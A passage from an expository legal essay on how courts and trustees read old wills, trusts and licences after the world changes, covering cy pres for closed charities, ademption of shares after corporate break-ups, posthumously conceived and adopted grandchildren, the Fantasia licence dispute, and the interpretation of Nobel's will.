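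In *Re Meyers* (1951), Mr Justice Harman avoided that kind of result. The will left money to both incorporated and unincorporated hospitals, and he thought it contrary to common sense to treat them differently, because the testator had paid no attention to the distinction. Most people who leave money to charity probably don't either. But later judges have treated *Re Meyers* as an exception that depended on its context, and Davis-White found nothing in Mrs Thompson's mixed list to justify following it.

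### Whether the body outlived the testator

If a named recipient no longer exists when the testator dies, the gift normally fails (or "lapses"). A charitable gift can still take effect if its purpose continues, or if the testator had a general charitable intent, meaning a wish to support a broad cause beyond the named body. If the charity closes after the testator dies, even soon after, the money is already committed to charity and does not return to the family.

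This makes the date of closure important, and a company can legally exist long after it stops operating. Law Journals' *Phillips v RSPB & ors* (2012) describes a gift to an owl sanctuary that was no longer functioning when the testator died. The sanctuary's company had not yet been dissolved, so the gift did not lapse. The court then used cy pres to send the money to a similar charity that had taken over a significant part of the sanctuary's birds.

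The Church of the Good Shepherd, a small independent Catholic church in London, once had a few thousand members but only a handful by 2008, according to London Law Map (2014). Its head, Mr Schroder, died in 1985, and his widow called herself its "sole custodian". When she went on holiday, the building stayed locked and there were no services. Her 1975 will left the residue of her estate, about £500,000, to the trustees of the church "at present meeting at Rookwood Road, London". After she died in 2008, the remaining members went their separate ways.

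In *Kings v Bultitude* (2010), the High Court held that the church had ended with her death and that her gift had depended on its survival. The court found no general charitable intent in her will, though gifts to other charities might have shown one. The money therefore went to Mrs Bultitude and others under the rules of intestacy, which decide who inherits property that no valid gift covers. The court kept the church's own assets for charity because they were already charitable.

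Neither the institution nor its work had survived, so the ruling fits both of those tests. It is less clear that it fits Mrs Schroder's wishes. She had kept a church going almost alone, and might have preferred to help another church rather than relatives who were not in her will, or might have thought no other church was an acceptable substitute. Her will gave the judge little evidence of her wishes, and she had written it more than thirty years earlier, when her husband was still alive.

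A gift to a church can survive the loss of the building if somebody is still there to receive the money. In her 1987 will, quoted in *Re Broadbent* on BAILII, a free database of judgments, Mrs Broadbent left a third of her residue to the vicar and churchwardens of St Matthew's, Stalybridge, for the church's "general purposes", with a request that they use it mainly to maintain the building. By the time she died in 1996, houses had replaced the church and nobody planned to build another. But according to the Law Gazette's *Wills*, trustees still held the proceeds of the sale under a 1913 trust, and the Court of Appeal upheld the gift in 2001.

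Merging charities have long kept the old charity as a shell so that it can receive legacies. An Act of 2006 also allowed them to register the merger, so that later gifts to the old charity pass to the new one. A case in 2012 exposed a gap. Mrs Midworth's will benefited only charities that existed when she died, so there was no gift to the old charity that could pass to the new one. Parliament has closed the gap for gifts that take effect after 7 March 2024.

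### The dentist's gift to a closed fund

Joseph Kimbrough, a St Louis dentist, arranged in 1955 for a trust to support a great-niece and two great-nephews for life. When the last of them died, what remained was to go to Washington University, where the Dental Alumni Development Fund was to have the "exclusive use" of it. Kimbrough lived until 1963. The university discontinued the fund two years later and closed its dental school in 1991. His great-niece, the last of the three, died in 2000, when the trust was worth about $2.8 million.

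Two great-great-nieces, Louise Obermeyer and Elizabeth Salmon, claimed the money. They argued that the words "exclusive use" showed that Kimbrough wanted to help only this fund, so cy pres did not apply and the money belonged to his heirs. The Missouri Supreme Court ruled against them in *Obermeyer v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2004, archived by the Ott Law Firm). Judge Michael Wolff wrote that Kimbrough had wanted to support dental education and dental medicine at the university, and that the fund was only his way of doing it.

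Wolff relied on several signs that Missouri courts associate with a general charitable intent. Kimbrough gave the university money rather than land, and he gave it outright. He did not ask for the money to return to his family if the fund closed, although he named the university as the substitute if gifts to relatives failed. His will left Obermeyer $5,000, and he provided nothing for Salmon. He had graduated from the dental school in 1894 and taught there, and he made eleven gifts to various parts of the university between 1954 and 1963.

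These signs vary in strength. Kimbrough may have left out a clause returning the money because he never imagined that the fund would close. Wolff also counted the tax saving as possible evidence of charitable intent, but people with narrow aims like to save tax too. The gifts to other parts of the university could mean that he was fond of the university as a whole, but that would not explain why the money should stay with dentistry. His career is better evidence, as is the gift itself, which named the university as recipient and a dental fund as the use.

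The dental school's staff and programmes had moved to the medical school and the main campus, so some of its work continued. One former teacher treated 20 to 22 children a day at a dental clinic and also worked with a cleft palate team. Another made dental prostheses for people with birth defects, injuries or cancer. The trial judge had ordered the university to use the money for one or two professorships in Kimbrough's name, in either cleft palate and facial deformities or surgery of the jaw and face with prosthetic dentistry, or in both. Wolff and his colleagues approved the order. The substitute was reasonable but far from exact, since the old fund had supported a school that trained ordinary dentists, whose degree the university no longer awarded.

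Because the fund was still open when Kimbrough died, an English court might not have needed to look for a general charitable intent. The High Court considered a similar problem in *Macintyre & Anor v Oliver & Ors* (2018), which concerned the will of Charles Hamblen-Thomas. He died in 1983, and his son received the income from his estate until 2014. A third of what remained then went to St Bartholomew's Hospital in London "so that it can be used" for the maternity ward. The ward was to continue giving each mother a card with a verse in memory of his wife, and anything left over was to buy an item for the children's unit. By then the hospital treated only cancer and heart disease. Master Shuman decided that "can" expressed a wish and imposed no duty, so the gift was valid and the hospital's managers could decide how to use it. This reading saved the gift easily, but it did less to keep the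 money for mothers and children than the Missouri order did to keep Kimbrough's for dentistry.

A testator can prevent much of this argument by naming a substitute. NYU Law's *Cy Pres Doctrine*, a survey of American cases, describes a gift to the Girl Scouts of Canton, Illinois, which no longer existed. A trial judge gave the money to another girls' organisation in the city. In 1981 a higher court ruled this wrong because the donor had named who should get the money if the gift failed.

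### Property that has gone

A will can also name a particular house, ring or holding of shares. If the testator no longer owns it when she dies, the gift usually fails, which is called ademption. A gift of £500 cannot fail in this way, because the executor can pay it out of anything in the estate. The traditional rule depends only on whether the testator still owned the property at death, not on what she intended. If a woman leaves her house to a nephew and then sells it to pay for a nursing home, he gets nothing under this rule, even if most of the money from the sale is still in her bank account when she dies.

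The Uniform Probate Code, a model law that American states can adopt, softens this rule. Under *Section 2-606. Nonademption of Specific Devises* (2015), the nephew could claim, in place of the house, any part of the price that the buyer still owed at her death. If the house had burned down or the government had taken it, he could claim any insurance money or compensation that was still unpaid. He could not claim money that she had already received under these provisions, so he could gain if an insurer was slow to pay.

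Courts have also long held that a gift survives if the property has changed "in name or form only". Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, took this test from an English case of 1907 and used it in *In re the Accounting of Brann* (1916). If a company reorganises and replaces its shares, the person who was left the old shares gets the new ones. The test is harder to apply when the owner keeps the old shares and receives others as well.

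### When one shareholding becomes eight

On 1 January 1984, the American telephone company AT&T split off its local telephone businesses into seven regional companies, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *The American Telephone and Telegraph Divestiture*. Shareholders kept their AT&T shares and received one share in each regional company for every ten they held. Anyone who had left "my AT&T stock" in a will now owned shares in eight companies instead of one.

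Bernard Bloom, a New York probate judge, dealt with such a will in *Matter of Strauss* (1987). In 1982 the testator had left 1,625 AT&T shares to seventeen people and the rest of her estate to five. When she died in 1985, she had 2,262 AT&T shares, worth $47,366, and shares in the regional companies worth $115,697. The seventeen would share about $34,000 if the gift covered only AT&T shares, and about $83,000 more if it also covered a proportionate part of the regional shares.

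Bloom chose the wider reading. An AT&T share had cost more than $57 when she signed and was worth about $21 when she died, so the regional companies had made up a large part of her gift. She had received their shares only because she owned AT&T, and the tax authorities did not treat them as income. He also thought it implausible that she meant the extra shares to go to the five people who were already inheriting the rest of a $600,000 estate.

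Cardozo had reached the opposite result in *Brann*. The testator had left thirty shares in Standard Oil to her brother and after him to two charities. A court then forced Standard Oil to break up, and she received shares in 39 subsidiaries. Cardozo admitted that "in strictness" there was no ademption, because she still had the thirty shares, but he found the comparison useful. He held that the new shares were separate property and went with the residue to her friend. Bloom thought Cardozo had really been trying to work out what she wanted. After the break-up she had added $1,700 of cash gifts to her will, and the estate would have had no money to pay them if the new shares had gone to the charities.

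A bequest is easier to carry out when a company has split than when a church has. An executor cannot pay the whole of one legacy to each of two congregations, but he can give one person all eight kinds of share, which together are worth roughly as much as the old holding. The difficulty in both share cases was deciding whether the testator meant to give that value or only the shares that still had the old name.

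The shareholding in the Florida District Court of Appeal's *McPhee v. Estate of Bahret* (1986) had changed even more. William Bahret had left his AT&T shares to his late wife's daughter. After the break-up, he accepted an offer to exchange his shares in the other regional companies for BellSouth shares. He died owning 452 AT&T shares and 681 BellSouth shares. The trial judge gave the BellSouth shares to the person who took the residue, but the appeal judges gave them to the stepdaughter. They reasoned that Bahret had put in no new money and had only chosen among options AT&T had offered, so his investment had changed in form but not in substance. They also noted that he had never shown any change of intention.

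Modern legislation settles most of these cases in advance. The Maine Legislature's *§2-605. Increase in securities; accessions* contains the Uniform Probate Code's rule on securities. If the testator owned the described shares when she signed the will, the gift includes securities of another company that she later receives through a merger, reorganisation "or other distribution". The seventeen people in *Strauss* would have won easily under this rule, and the two charities in *Brann* would probably have won too. Executors no longer need to guess what each testator wanted, but the rule will sometimes defeat the wishes of someone who, like the testator in *Brann*, had other plans for the new shares.

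The rule excludes cash paid out before death. If AT&T had sold its local businesses and sent shareholders the money, people who were left AT&T shares in a will would have received only the shares. The shares would have lost about as much value as they did in 1984, so the rule still depends partly on the form of the property.

### Guessing what the testator would have said

Judges sometimes ask what a testator would have said about an event she overlooked. Violet Hamblen-Thomas, Charles's wife, left her estate in trust for their son and then for his children. If he had none, it was to go to her friend Enid, or to Enid's daughter Victoria if Enid died before Violet. Enid outlived Violet by 25 years but died before the son, who had no children. Violet had not provided for this, and Master Shuman held that Enid's claim had failed. But the High Court was satisfied that Violet, if asked, would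 have chosen Victoria, and read the will as if she had said so.

That approach goes back to a 1711 case in which a man had left property to a child he wrongly believed his wife was expecting. It has limits, and in *Re Bailey* (1951) the Court of Appeal refused to fill a rather similar gap. One judge said it was not a court's function "to improve upon or perfect" a will.

Occasionally the testator has said what she wants. NYU Law summarises a Maryland case in which a woman left 80 per cent of her estate to Gallaudet University and 20 per cent to a nursing home run by the Daughters of the American Revolution. When she learned that the Daughters had no nursing home, she told her lawyer to leave everything to Gallaudet, but she never signed a new will. The Maryland courts considered that conversation and in 1999 refused to apply cy pres in the Daughters' favour.

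English judges can only hear evidence of what a testator told people if part of the will is meaningless or ambiguous. Davis-White had little doubt that some of Mrs Thompson's gifts met that condition, but nobody could tell him what she had meant.

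## Words for relatives, technologies and activities whose coverage changes

Courts give the name of a hospital or society the meaning it had on the day the testator signed the will. General words such as "children" and "motion picture" are harder to interpret, because they outlast any one institution and come to cover things nobody had thought of. The word "settlers" caused a long dispute of this kind over Bryan Mullanphy's bequest in St Louis.

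A reader can limit such a word to the kinds of case it covered when the principal wrote it, apply its original meaning to whatever fits that meaning now, or give it today's meaning. Suppose a man died in 1940, when "grandchild" meant a biological child of one's son or daughter, and left £300 to be shared among his grandchildren when his last child died. Three people now claim the money. Ann's parents conceived her in the ordinary way, Ben's mother conceived him after his father's death from sperm his father had frozen, and Clare is adopted. If the word covers only the kinds of grandchild that existed in 1940, Ann takes the whole £300. If the 1940 meaning applies to present facts, Ben is a biological child too, and he and Ann get £150 each. If today's meaning applies, Clare also counts, and all three get £100 each.

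The middle reading, which seems the natural compromise because it keeps the testator's meaning and lets the facts change, works only if that meaning is definite enough to apply. Nobody in 1940 had any reason to ask whether a man could have a biological child whom his widow conceived after his death, so this is a case of what Waismann called open texture.

### Children conceived after their father's death

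On 31 December 1969, a man identified in court papers as Martin B. set up seven trusts for his family. While his wife was alive, the trustees could pay capital to his "issue". After she died, the rest was to go to his "issue" or "descendants", unless she used her power to choose the recipients from among them and certain others.

Martin's son James learned that he had Hodgkin's lymphoma and froze some semen, leaving instructions that his wife Nancy should control it if he died. James died in January 2001, and Martin died six months later. Nancy had a son by in vitro fertilisation in October 2004 and another in August 2006. Martin's trustees asked New York's Surrogate's Court, which deals with estates, whether they could treat the boys as Martin's issue. Roth (2007) decided in *Matter of Martin B* that they could.

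New York law governed one of the trusts and District of Columbia law governed the other six, and neither place had a statute on the point. Both had old statutes giving posthumous children the same rights as children alive when the parent died. Read literally, these covered the boys, but Roth presumed that the legislators had in mind only children already in the womb. In 2006 New York had barred children conceived after a parent's death from claiming as "after-born" children under that parent's will, unless the will provided for them, but that rule did not apply to a gift from a grandfather.

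Roth accepted that Martin could not have had such children in mind in 1969, but she did not think this ruled them out. She relied partly on a principle from earlier law on adoption and donor insemination, that if someone considers a child his own, society should do so too. James had agreed to the use of his semen after his death, so by that principle the boys were his. She also noted that the trusts provided equally for Martin's two sons and their families, and concluded that he "intended all members of his bloodline to receive their share".

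These two reasons cover different people. A bloodline test includes a child conceived from James's semen without his consent and excludes a child he adopted. A test of whom James accepted as his own does the opposite. The boys passed both tests, so Roth did not have to choose between them, but trustees of another family's trust might have to.

Roth also claimed more about Martin's intention than her evidence supports. Equal treatment of his two sons' families shows how Martin wanted to divide the money, but not who belongs to each family. He outlived James by six months, and Roth did not discuss whether he knew about the semen. Nobody opposed the trustees' application, although including the boys would reduce what was available to Martin's two other grandchildren, who were already adults.

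A more practical objection is that trustees cannot know who the beneficiaries are while semen remains in storage. Roth could set this aside because the rest of James's sample had been destroyed. Other states had set deadlines for children claiming from a dead parent. Louisiana required birth within three years of the death and California required conception within two, so James's sons would not have qualified in either state. Roth sent her decision to the judiciary committees of the state legislature and asked for a comprehensive law. In 2014 New York allowed children conceived after a parent's death to inherit if, among other conditions, they were in the womb within 24 months of the death or born within 33. James's sons were born 45 and 67 months after he died, so they would have missed these deadlines too. The lawyer Rikoon stresses how specific the law's requirements are.

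An adjective can make an old family word much narrower. In 2011 the same court read "lawful issue" in Lydia Butler Dwight's trust to exclude children of unmarried parents. Glen (2012) recounted that ruling in *Matter of Dwight*, when a woman who said she was Dwight's great-granddaughter asked Glen to reopen the question.

### Adopted grandchildren and a will of 1946

Henry Hand signed his will in May 1946 and died in June 1947. He left the residue of his estate to his three children for life, and each child's share was then to go to that child's children. His son Kenneth had two adopted children and no others. When Kenneth died in 2008, either they or their cousins were entitled to his share.

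In 1946, under an Act of 1926, "children" in a will did not include adopted children unless the testator showed that he wanted to include them. Parliament later reversed this rule but kept it for older wills. Law Gazette's *Inheritance rights* reports that *Re Erskine 1948 Trust* (2012) restated the general principle that courts identify beneficiaries by the law in force when the testator died. Kenneth's children could not rely on open texture or temporal externalism, because the law already settled cases like theirs.

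The children accepted all this and relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects family life and forbids discrimination in that protection. Rose (2017), in *Hand and Another v George*, ruled in their favour. The European Court of Human Rights had already held that inheritance between grandparents and grandchildren is closely enough connected with family life for the Convention to apply. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Convention’s prohibition on discrimination may apply to pre-Human Rights Act wills* (2017), Rose found that the legislation itself breached the Convention. The Adoption Act 1976 treated adopted children as their adoptive parents' own, and would have done so for Hand's will if Parliament had not exempted earlier documents.

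The Human Rights Act 1998 requires judges to read legislation of any date compatibly with the Convention as far as they can. Rose therefore added words to the exception so that it protected only beneficiaries who had "done something to avail" themselves of their property rights before the Act came into force in October 2000. Kenneth's nephews and nieces had not. She denied that this was truly retrospective, because whether Kenneth had children was a question that arose only when he died. According to Wilberforce Chambers, she also said that the nephews and nieces could never have counted on a fixed sum, because there might have been any number of grandchildren.

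In *A vested interest in the Hand*, the barrister Ruth Hughes argued that the answer should have been simple. The law was clear when Hand made his will, she pointed out, and he was entitled to rely on it "whether he consciously did so or not". He died before anyone had drafted the Convention, and she doubted that Parliament meant the 1998 Act to redirect property under the wills of people who had died so long ago. She did welcome the ruling for not relying on highly unusual circumstances, which were the only reason the adopted children had won in *Erskine*. She thought the *Erskine* approach would have left every later family to argue over its own facts.

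Hughes's point about reliance is hard to answer. A testator in 1946 who wanted to leave out adopted grandchildren had no reason to write anything, because the law already excluded them. Seventy years later, Rose ruled that the same wording included them. There is no sign that Hand had thought about adoption, so he may well have been content with the result, but the ruling would apply equally to someone who had asked a solicitor about the old rule and been glad of it. Rose gave "children" its modern coverage on the ground that the law should not discriminate, and did not claim to have discovered what Hand meant. Her reason can justify the outcome without showing that Hand would have accepted it.

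Later judges have followed her. John Druce, a solicitor, had created a trust in 1959 for the male descendants of his brothers and sisters. By 2019 it held about £1.29 million, which the trustees had to distribute on 10 December. Thirty people clearly qualified, but five others were in doubt because four had parents who never married and one was the son of a woman adopted overseas. In *Monkcom & Anor Re JC Druce Settlement*, Keyser (2019) called the result in Hand's case "striking" and noted that nobody had tested it in the Court of Appeal, but he saw no proper reason to depart from it and extended it to children of unmarried parents. Duncan, in *Retroactive human rights law*, reports that Keyser also accepted the argument about the adopted mother. Payments made before October 2000 remained valid.

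*Druce* adds less authority than it seems to. The people affected agreed to the claim, and Keyser decided only whether the trustees could safely act on a barrister's written opinion. The trust also remained limited to men and boys. Druce had written that restriction himself, whereas the exclusion of children of unmarried parents came from the general law.

*Goodrich v AB* (2022) concerned a trust that a children's publisher set up in 1989 for its employees and their families. According to Law Journals, the court read "spouse" to include civil partners and same-sex spouses, neither of whom English law recognised in 1989. It reasoned that the founder wanted to reward his staff and, by extension, their dependants. Despite that purpose, it excluded stepchildren from "children", although many of them are dependants too, because legislation had widened the word's legal meaning to cover adopted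 children and those of unmarried parents but had never added stepchildren.

A drafter can try to stop a word's meaning from changing. The trusts of the Longleat estate in Wiltshire expressly keep the meanings that "child" and "issue" had at common law before 1970. The Marquess and Marchioness of Bath's second son, Henry, was born in 2016 to a surrogate mother in the United States. He is genetically their child, but Today's Wills and Probate reports that the old definitions left it doubtful whether he was a beneficiary. The common law before 1970 had no rule made for a couple's genetic child carried by another woman. In May 2026, in a decision summarised in 5 Stone Buildings' *Cator & Ors v Thynn & Anor*, the High Court allowed the trustees to add him as a beneficiary.

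### Stravinsky's music on video

In January 1939 the composer Igor Stravinsky accepted $6,000 from Walt Disney's company for the use of *The Rite of Spring* in a film. The agreement allowed Disney to record the music "in any manner, medium or form" and use it in one motion picture. American copyright law did not protect the piece, so Disney needed the licence only abroad. Disney released the film, *Fantasia*, in cinemas in 1940 and on video in 1991, earning more than $360 million from the video. The publisher Boosey & Hawkes, which had acquired Stravinsky's copyright, sued in 1993, arguing that a licence for a motion picture did not cover video cassettes and laser discs.

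The same appeal court had dealt with a similar claim about television. In 1930 Hans Bartsch acquired the film rights in a German musical play and sold them to Warner Brothers, which passed them to Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer. MGM made the film *Maytime* and began licensing it for television in 1958. Bartsch's widow objected that film rights in 1930 did not include broadcasting.

In *Bartsch v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer, Inc*, Friendly (1968) thought any attempt to reconstruct the parties' intentions after nearly forty years was "doomed to failure". Bartsch was dead, and the Warner lawyer could not remember the negotiation. Friendly took two approaches from a treatise on copyright. Under the narrow one, a licence covers only the undisputed core of a word's meaning, so "motion picture rights" would cover only showing a film in a cinema. Under the broad one, it covers any use that can reasonably be said to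 fall within the medium described. He preferred the broad approach. The agreement gave the right to "exhibit" the film, which he took to mean showing it by any method, and an owner who wanted to limit that to cinemas could have said so.

Friendly also pointed to a practical problem with the narrow approach. The film's owner and the play's owner might each be able to block a broadcast, and then nobody would see *Maytime* on television. He relied on the date as well, because people who knew the film business in 1930 already saw that television might become important, and Bartsch was an experienced businessman. Friendly distinguished an earlier New York case in which the new medium had been completely unknown when the parties signed, and another about a prize fighter whom a court had not expected to know about television in 1935.

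Leval (1998), in *Boosey & Hawkes Music Publishers, Ltd. v. The Walt Disney Company*, applied the same test to *Fantasia*. He denied that the test favoured film companies, holding that if a contract is more reasonably read one way, whoever wants an exception has to negotiate for it. He found that the words "any manner, medium or form" plainly covered recording on a cassette, and he saw no reason why a film on a cassette should stop being a motion picture. Stravinsky had reserved all rights he did not grant, but Leval thought this did not help identify which rights those were. He also thought that searching for the parties' intention was unlikely to help "when the subject of the inquiry is something the parties were not thinking about".

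Other American courts had decided differently. In 1988 one held that a licence to use music in a television production did not cover video cassettes, partly because copyright law exists for the benefit of authors. In 1993 another ruled similarly on cartoons of the storybook monkey Curious George, licensed for "television viewing". The contracts partly explain the different results, since "television viewing" describes how people watch and "motion picture" describes what they watch. Wording matters even within the same circuit. In 2001 Stein, a trial judge in New York, held that the right to publish a work "in book form" did not give Random House the right to sell it as an e-book.

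The main weakness of Leval's test is that it expects people to bargain over things they cannot foresee. He admitted that depriving an author of the profits from an unforeseen market was "not an altogether happy solution". In Stravinsky's case, he could point to evidence that a small home market for feature films already existed in 1939. Without such evidence, expecting Stravinsky to have written an exception would seem much less fair.

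Leval left open whether Disney could sell the videos, because he found another clause unclear enough to need a trial. It made the right to record conditional on performance in cinemas licensed by ASCAP, an American society that collects fees for composers, or by a similar body. The trial judge had taken this to forbid sales to the public. Leval replied that Disney had met the clause's literal terms long ago by showing the film in two or more licensed cinemas. American cinemas had stopped using ASCAP licences after a court ruling in 1948, and film contracts of the time commonly contained the same clause. On Boosey's reading, countless films would have become impossible to show in the United States once the licences named in their contracts disappeared.

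Leval's reasoning applies only partly to a will. He thought Disney should be able to rely on the words because it had paid for its rights and planned around them, whereas Hand's grandchildren had paid nothing for theirs. The broad approach is most useful to executors and trustees in cases like Bartsch's, where nobody can recover what the writer intended and the words easily cover the new case.

### Nobel's prizes

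Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, signed his will in Paris on 27 November 1895 and died a year later. He left most of his fortune to fund annual prizes for those who "during the preceding year" had conferred the greatest benefit on mankind, in physics, chemistry, physiology or medicine, literature and peace. Unlike a judge dividing an estate, the prize committees have to apply his words again every year.

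The phrase "the preceding year" in Alfred Nobel's will has not changed its meaning, but the people who set up the prizes doubted that anyone could judge a discovery so quickly. Under the Nobel Foundation's statutes, which the Swedish king approved in 1900, the phrase therefore covers the most recent achievements, and older work only if its significance has recently become apparent. Wilhelm Röntgen won the first physics prize in 1901 for his discovery of X-rays, which he had made nineteen days before Nobel signed the will. Peyton Rous received the medical prize in 1966 for work on tumour viruses that he had published in 1911.

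Waiting lets the committees identify the greatest benefit more reliably, which was Nobel's larger aim. But Ragnar Sohlman, Nobel's former assistant and one of his executors, recalled that Nobel also hoped to make promising researchers financially independent so that they could get on with their work, and waiting works against that. Rous was 87 when he collected his prize. Still, Sohlman helped draw up the statutes, and people who had known Nobel could object to them at the time, an advantage no later reinterpretation has had.

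"Physics" has changed more gradually. In 1895 it covered subjects such as mechanics, heat, light and electricity. Nobody knew of the atomic nucleus then, but studying it fits the 1895 idea of physics as the science of matter and energy, so prizes for nuclear physics need only the middle reading. Astronomy was already a separate science, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awards the prize, largely excluded it for decades. The 1974 award to Martin Ryle and Antony Hewish for radio astronomy usually counts as the first for astronomical research. In 2021 two of the three winners were climate modellers, and in 2024 John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won for work on artificial neural networks.

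Some physicists complained that the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded for computer science. The academy could defend the award by pointing to the methods used, since Hopfield had borrowed his model from the physics of magnetic materials. But in 1895, when Nobel signed his will, "physics" referred to what people studied. The will also asked for the most important "discovery or invention", and Nobel made his fortune from inventions, so his wording clearly covers a useful device. It is less clear whether he would have wanted the physics prize to reward physicists' work in other subjects.

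The peace prize has caused the most serious dispute. Nobel wanted it to go to whoever had done the most or best work for "fraternity between nations", for the abolition or reduction of standing armies, and for the holding and promotion of peace congresses. In 1895 a peace congress was a recognisable event. Campaigners had held one nearly every year since 1889 to argue for disarmament and for arbitration between states, and Nobel's friend Bertha von Suttner was among their leaders. He left a committee of five, elected by the Norwegian parliament, to choose the winners.

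That committee has gone well beyond the peace movement. It has rewarded Norman Borlaug for improving crops, Wangari Maathai for planting trees and Al Gore for his work on climate change. It has also interpreted "peace congresses" broadly, by considering what such meetings were for. When it chose the European Union in 2012, it described the Union's work as a form of the peace congresses Nobel had mentioned. In 2015 it compared those congresses to the national dialogue organised by four Tunisian groups. In 2025 it said that the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado met all three of Nobel's criteria, because she had united the opposition, resisted the militarisation of society and supported a peaceful transition to democracy.

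Fredrik Heffermehl, a Norwegian lawyer and peace campaigner, argued from 2008 that many of the awards were unlawful. He relied on the ordinary rule that a will means what the testator meant, and looked for that meaning in Nobel's letters to Suttner and in the politics of the 1890s. Nobel had described the winners as "champions of peace", which Heffermehl took to mean people working to replace armies with international law. In his view, the politicians who chose the committee had little sympathy with that programme and had substituted a general idea of doing good.

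Geir Lundestad, the committee's secretary, rejected this. He said in 2012 that fighting climate change was closely related to fraternity between nations, since the survival of some states depended on it. The statutes also rule out appeals against the choice of a winner. Heffermehl complained to the County Administrative Board of Stockholm, which supervises Swedish foundations, and early in 2012 it asked the Nobel Foundation to respond. The board closed the matter that March without taking action, but it held that the foundation's directors were ultimately responsible for keeping the prizes within the purpose of the will, including the peace prize, whose winner a Norwegian committee picks.

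Heffermehl's argument about what "peace congresses" meant in 1895 was more convincing than his opponents'. Uniting one country's opposition is very different from holding a meeting of disarmament campaigners, and it is not obviously fraternity *between* nations. He was less convincing in treating the whole clause as a disarmament programme, because "fraternity between nations" is much broader than the two phrases that follow it. Nobel also left no instructions about what to do if the congresses declined or peace campaigners turned to other methods. The committee could have admitted that most of what one of Nobel's three phrases referred to had disappeared, and relied openly on the other two.

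## How courts replace a charitable purpose that has failed

When the work their founder described becomes impossible, the trustees of most old charities have to ask a court or a regulator to redirect the money under the doctrine of cy pres, from an old French phrase for "as near as possible". The Nobel committee, by contrast, can interpret the phrases in Nobel's will broadly without asking a court.

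The idea behind cy-près is much older than the name. *An Historical and Empirical Analysis of the Cy-près Doctrine* (Ryan, 2023) describes a Roman case in which a man left a city money for yearly games in his memory, although such games were illegal. The jurist Modestinus thought it unjust to give the money back to the heirs, and wanted them and the city's leading men to look for a lawful way of preserving his memory. In medieval England, people gave to charity partly to secure a place in heaven, and it seemed unfair for a donor to lose that place because something unforeseen had upset his plan.

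### From a failed gift to a new one

Johnson's *Limiting Dead Hand Control of Charitable Trusts* lists three conditions that most American courts have traditionally required before redirecting a gift. The donor must have created a valid charitable trust. Its purpose must have become illegal, impossible or impracticable. The donor must have had a general charitable intent, so that changing the terms would not defeat what she wanted. A court that finds all three then chooses a new purpose close to the old one.

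Suppose a woman died in 1900 and left £1,000 to buy coal each winter for poor widows in her village, where nobody now has a coal fire. The gift was valid because relieving poverty is a charitable purpose, but buying coal no longer helps anyone. Her intent is harder to establish. She probably wanted the widows to be warm, but if her brother was the village coal merchant, she may also have wanted to give him business. A court that accepts that she cared about the widows will probably let the trustees pay heating bills. It is unlikely to let them build a playground, even if more people would use it.

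Courts differ on how hard the original purpose must be to carry out before they will replace it. NYU Law cites a 1993 Colorado decision in which "impracticable" meant only that the donor's wish had become reasonably difficult to carry out. The money was for hospital stays by members of a fraternal society, and the court let the fund pay for other health care the hospital gave them.

### The American code and the English Act

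Section 413 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, makes the requirement of general charitable intent much easier to meet. If a charitable purpose becomes unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful, the trust does not fail and the property does not go back to the donor's family. A court may redirect the property in a way consistent with the donor's charitable purposes. *Beyond Donor Intent* describes the effect as a rebuttable presumption of general intent, so trustees no longer have to prove it, and anyone who wants the money back has to disprove it. Under this rule, the Missouri judges who searched the dentist Joseph Kimbrough's life for signs of such an intent would have started by assuming that he had one.

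A donor can direct that the money go to relatives if the purpose fails. Under the code, however, a court can override that direction unless the trust is less than 21 years old or the property is to return to a living donor.

In England, the *Charities Act 2011* (2011) allows cy pres in several cases besides impossibility. A court or the Charity Commission, which regulates charities, can redirect the money if the charity has fulfilled its purpose as far as it can, if the purpose uses only part of the money, or if someone else now provides for it adequately. They can also do so if the purpose refers to a class of people that is no longer suitable, or is no longer an effective use of the money. In judging what is suitable or effective, they consider both the "spirit of the gift" and present social and economic circumstances.

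English judges look for a general charitable intent only if the purpose had already failed when the gift was due to take effect, as with Mrs Schroder's church. As an exception, if a donor gave a charity no more than £120 in a year, the charity can normally use the money for another purpose unless the donor asked in writing to have it back.

An English court choosing a substitute must consider the spirit of the original gift, the desirability of a purpose close to the old one, and the need for a purpose that is suitable and effective today. Section 413 has no equivalent of the last requirement, although a court can hardly ignore it in practice.

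Closeness to the original purpose conflicted with present usefulness in the case of a fund for paying off Britain's national debt. In 1928 Gaspard Farrer, a retired partner in the bank Barings, anonymously put about £500,000 in trust to grow until it could pay off the whole debt. He hoped that other rich people would see the fund growing and add to it. According to Lewison (2023), in *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited v H.M. Attorney General*, the fund had reached £512 million by July 2020, while the debt had grown from £7.6 billion to £2,004 billion. The fund had risen from 0.007 to 0.026 per cent of the debt, but Zacaroli, the High Court judge who first heard the case, thought the chance of its ever being large enough was "vanishingly small".

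The Attorney General wanted to put the money towards the national debt at once. The trustee wanted a new body to spend it on charitable work across the United Kingdom and encourage others to give. An economist calculated that paying it towards the debt would save £5.6 million a year in interest, enough to raise spending on each primary-school pupil by £1.19. The judge, Zacaroli, still chose the Attorney General's plan, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision.

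That plan was closer to the deed, which already let the trustees pay part of the fund towards the debt in a national emergency. But it gave up the long accumulation, which Zacaroli had earlier called an "inherent requirement" of the gift. The trustee's plan gave up the aim of repaying the debt but kept Farrer's hope of inspiring generosity.

### Why private gifts get no such rescue

A failed private gift normally goes to whoever takes the rest of the estate, or to the heirs. If Farrer had left the money to a friend who died before him, no court would have chosen a similar person to receive it.

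In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), Horace Gray of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court explained why the law treats charities differently from private trusts. The whole public has an interest in a charity, so the law allows it to last forever, whereas a private trust could tie up property only for the lifetimes of people already living plus 21 years. The longer a trust lasts, the more likely it is that unforeseen events will make its details unworkable, and the more distant the heirs become from a donor who had openly chosen to give the money to someone else. Many old charities would therefore fail if courts could not change their terms.

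Another, simpler reason is that a charity is for an indefinite number of people, so there is nearly always someone else the money could help. When a private gift fails because the particular people it was meant for are dead, the donor has chosen nobody else to receive it.

Gray's point about distant heirs was weak in the case he was deciding. Francis Jackson had been dead for only about five years, and his daughter Harriette Palmer and her family were opposing his charitable gifts.

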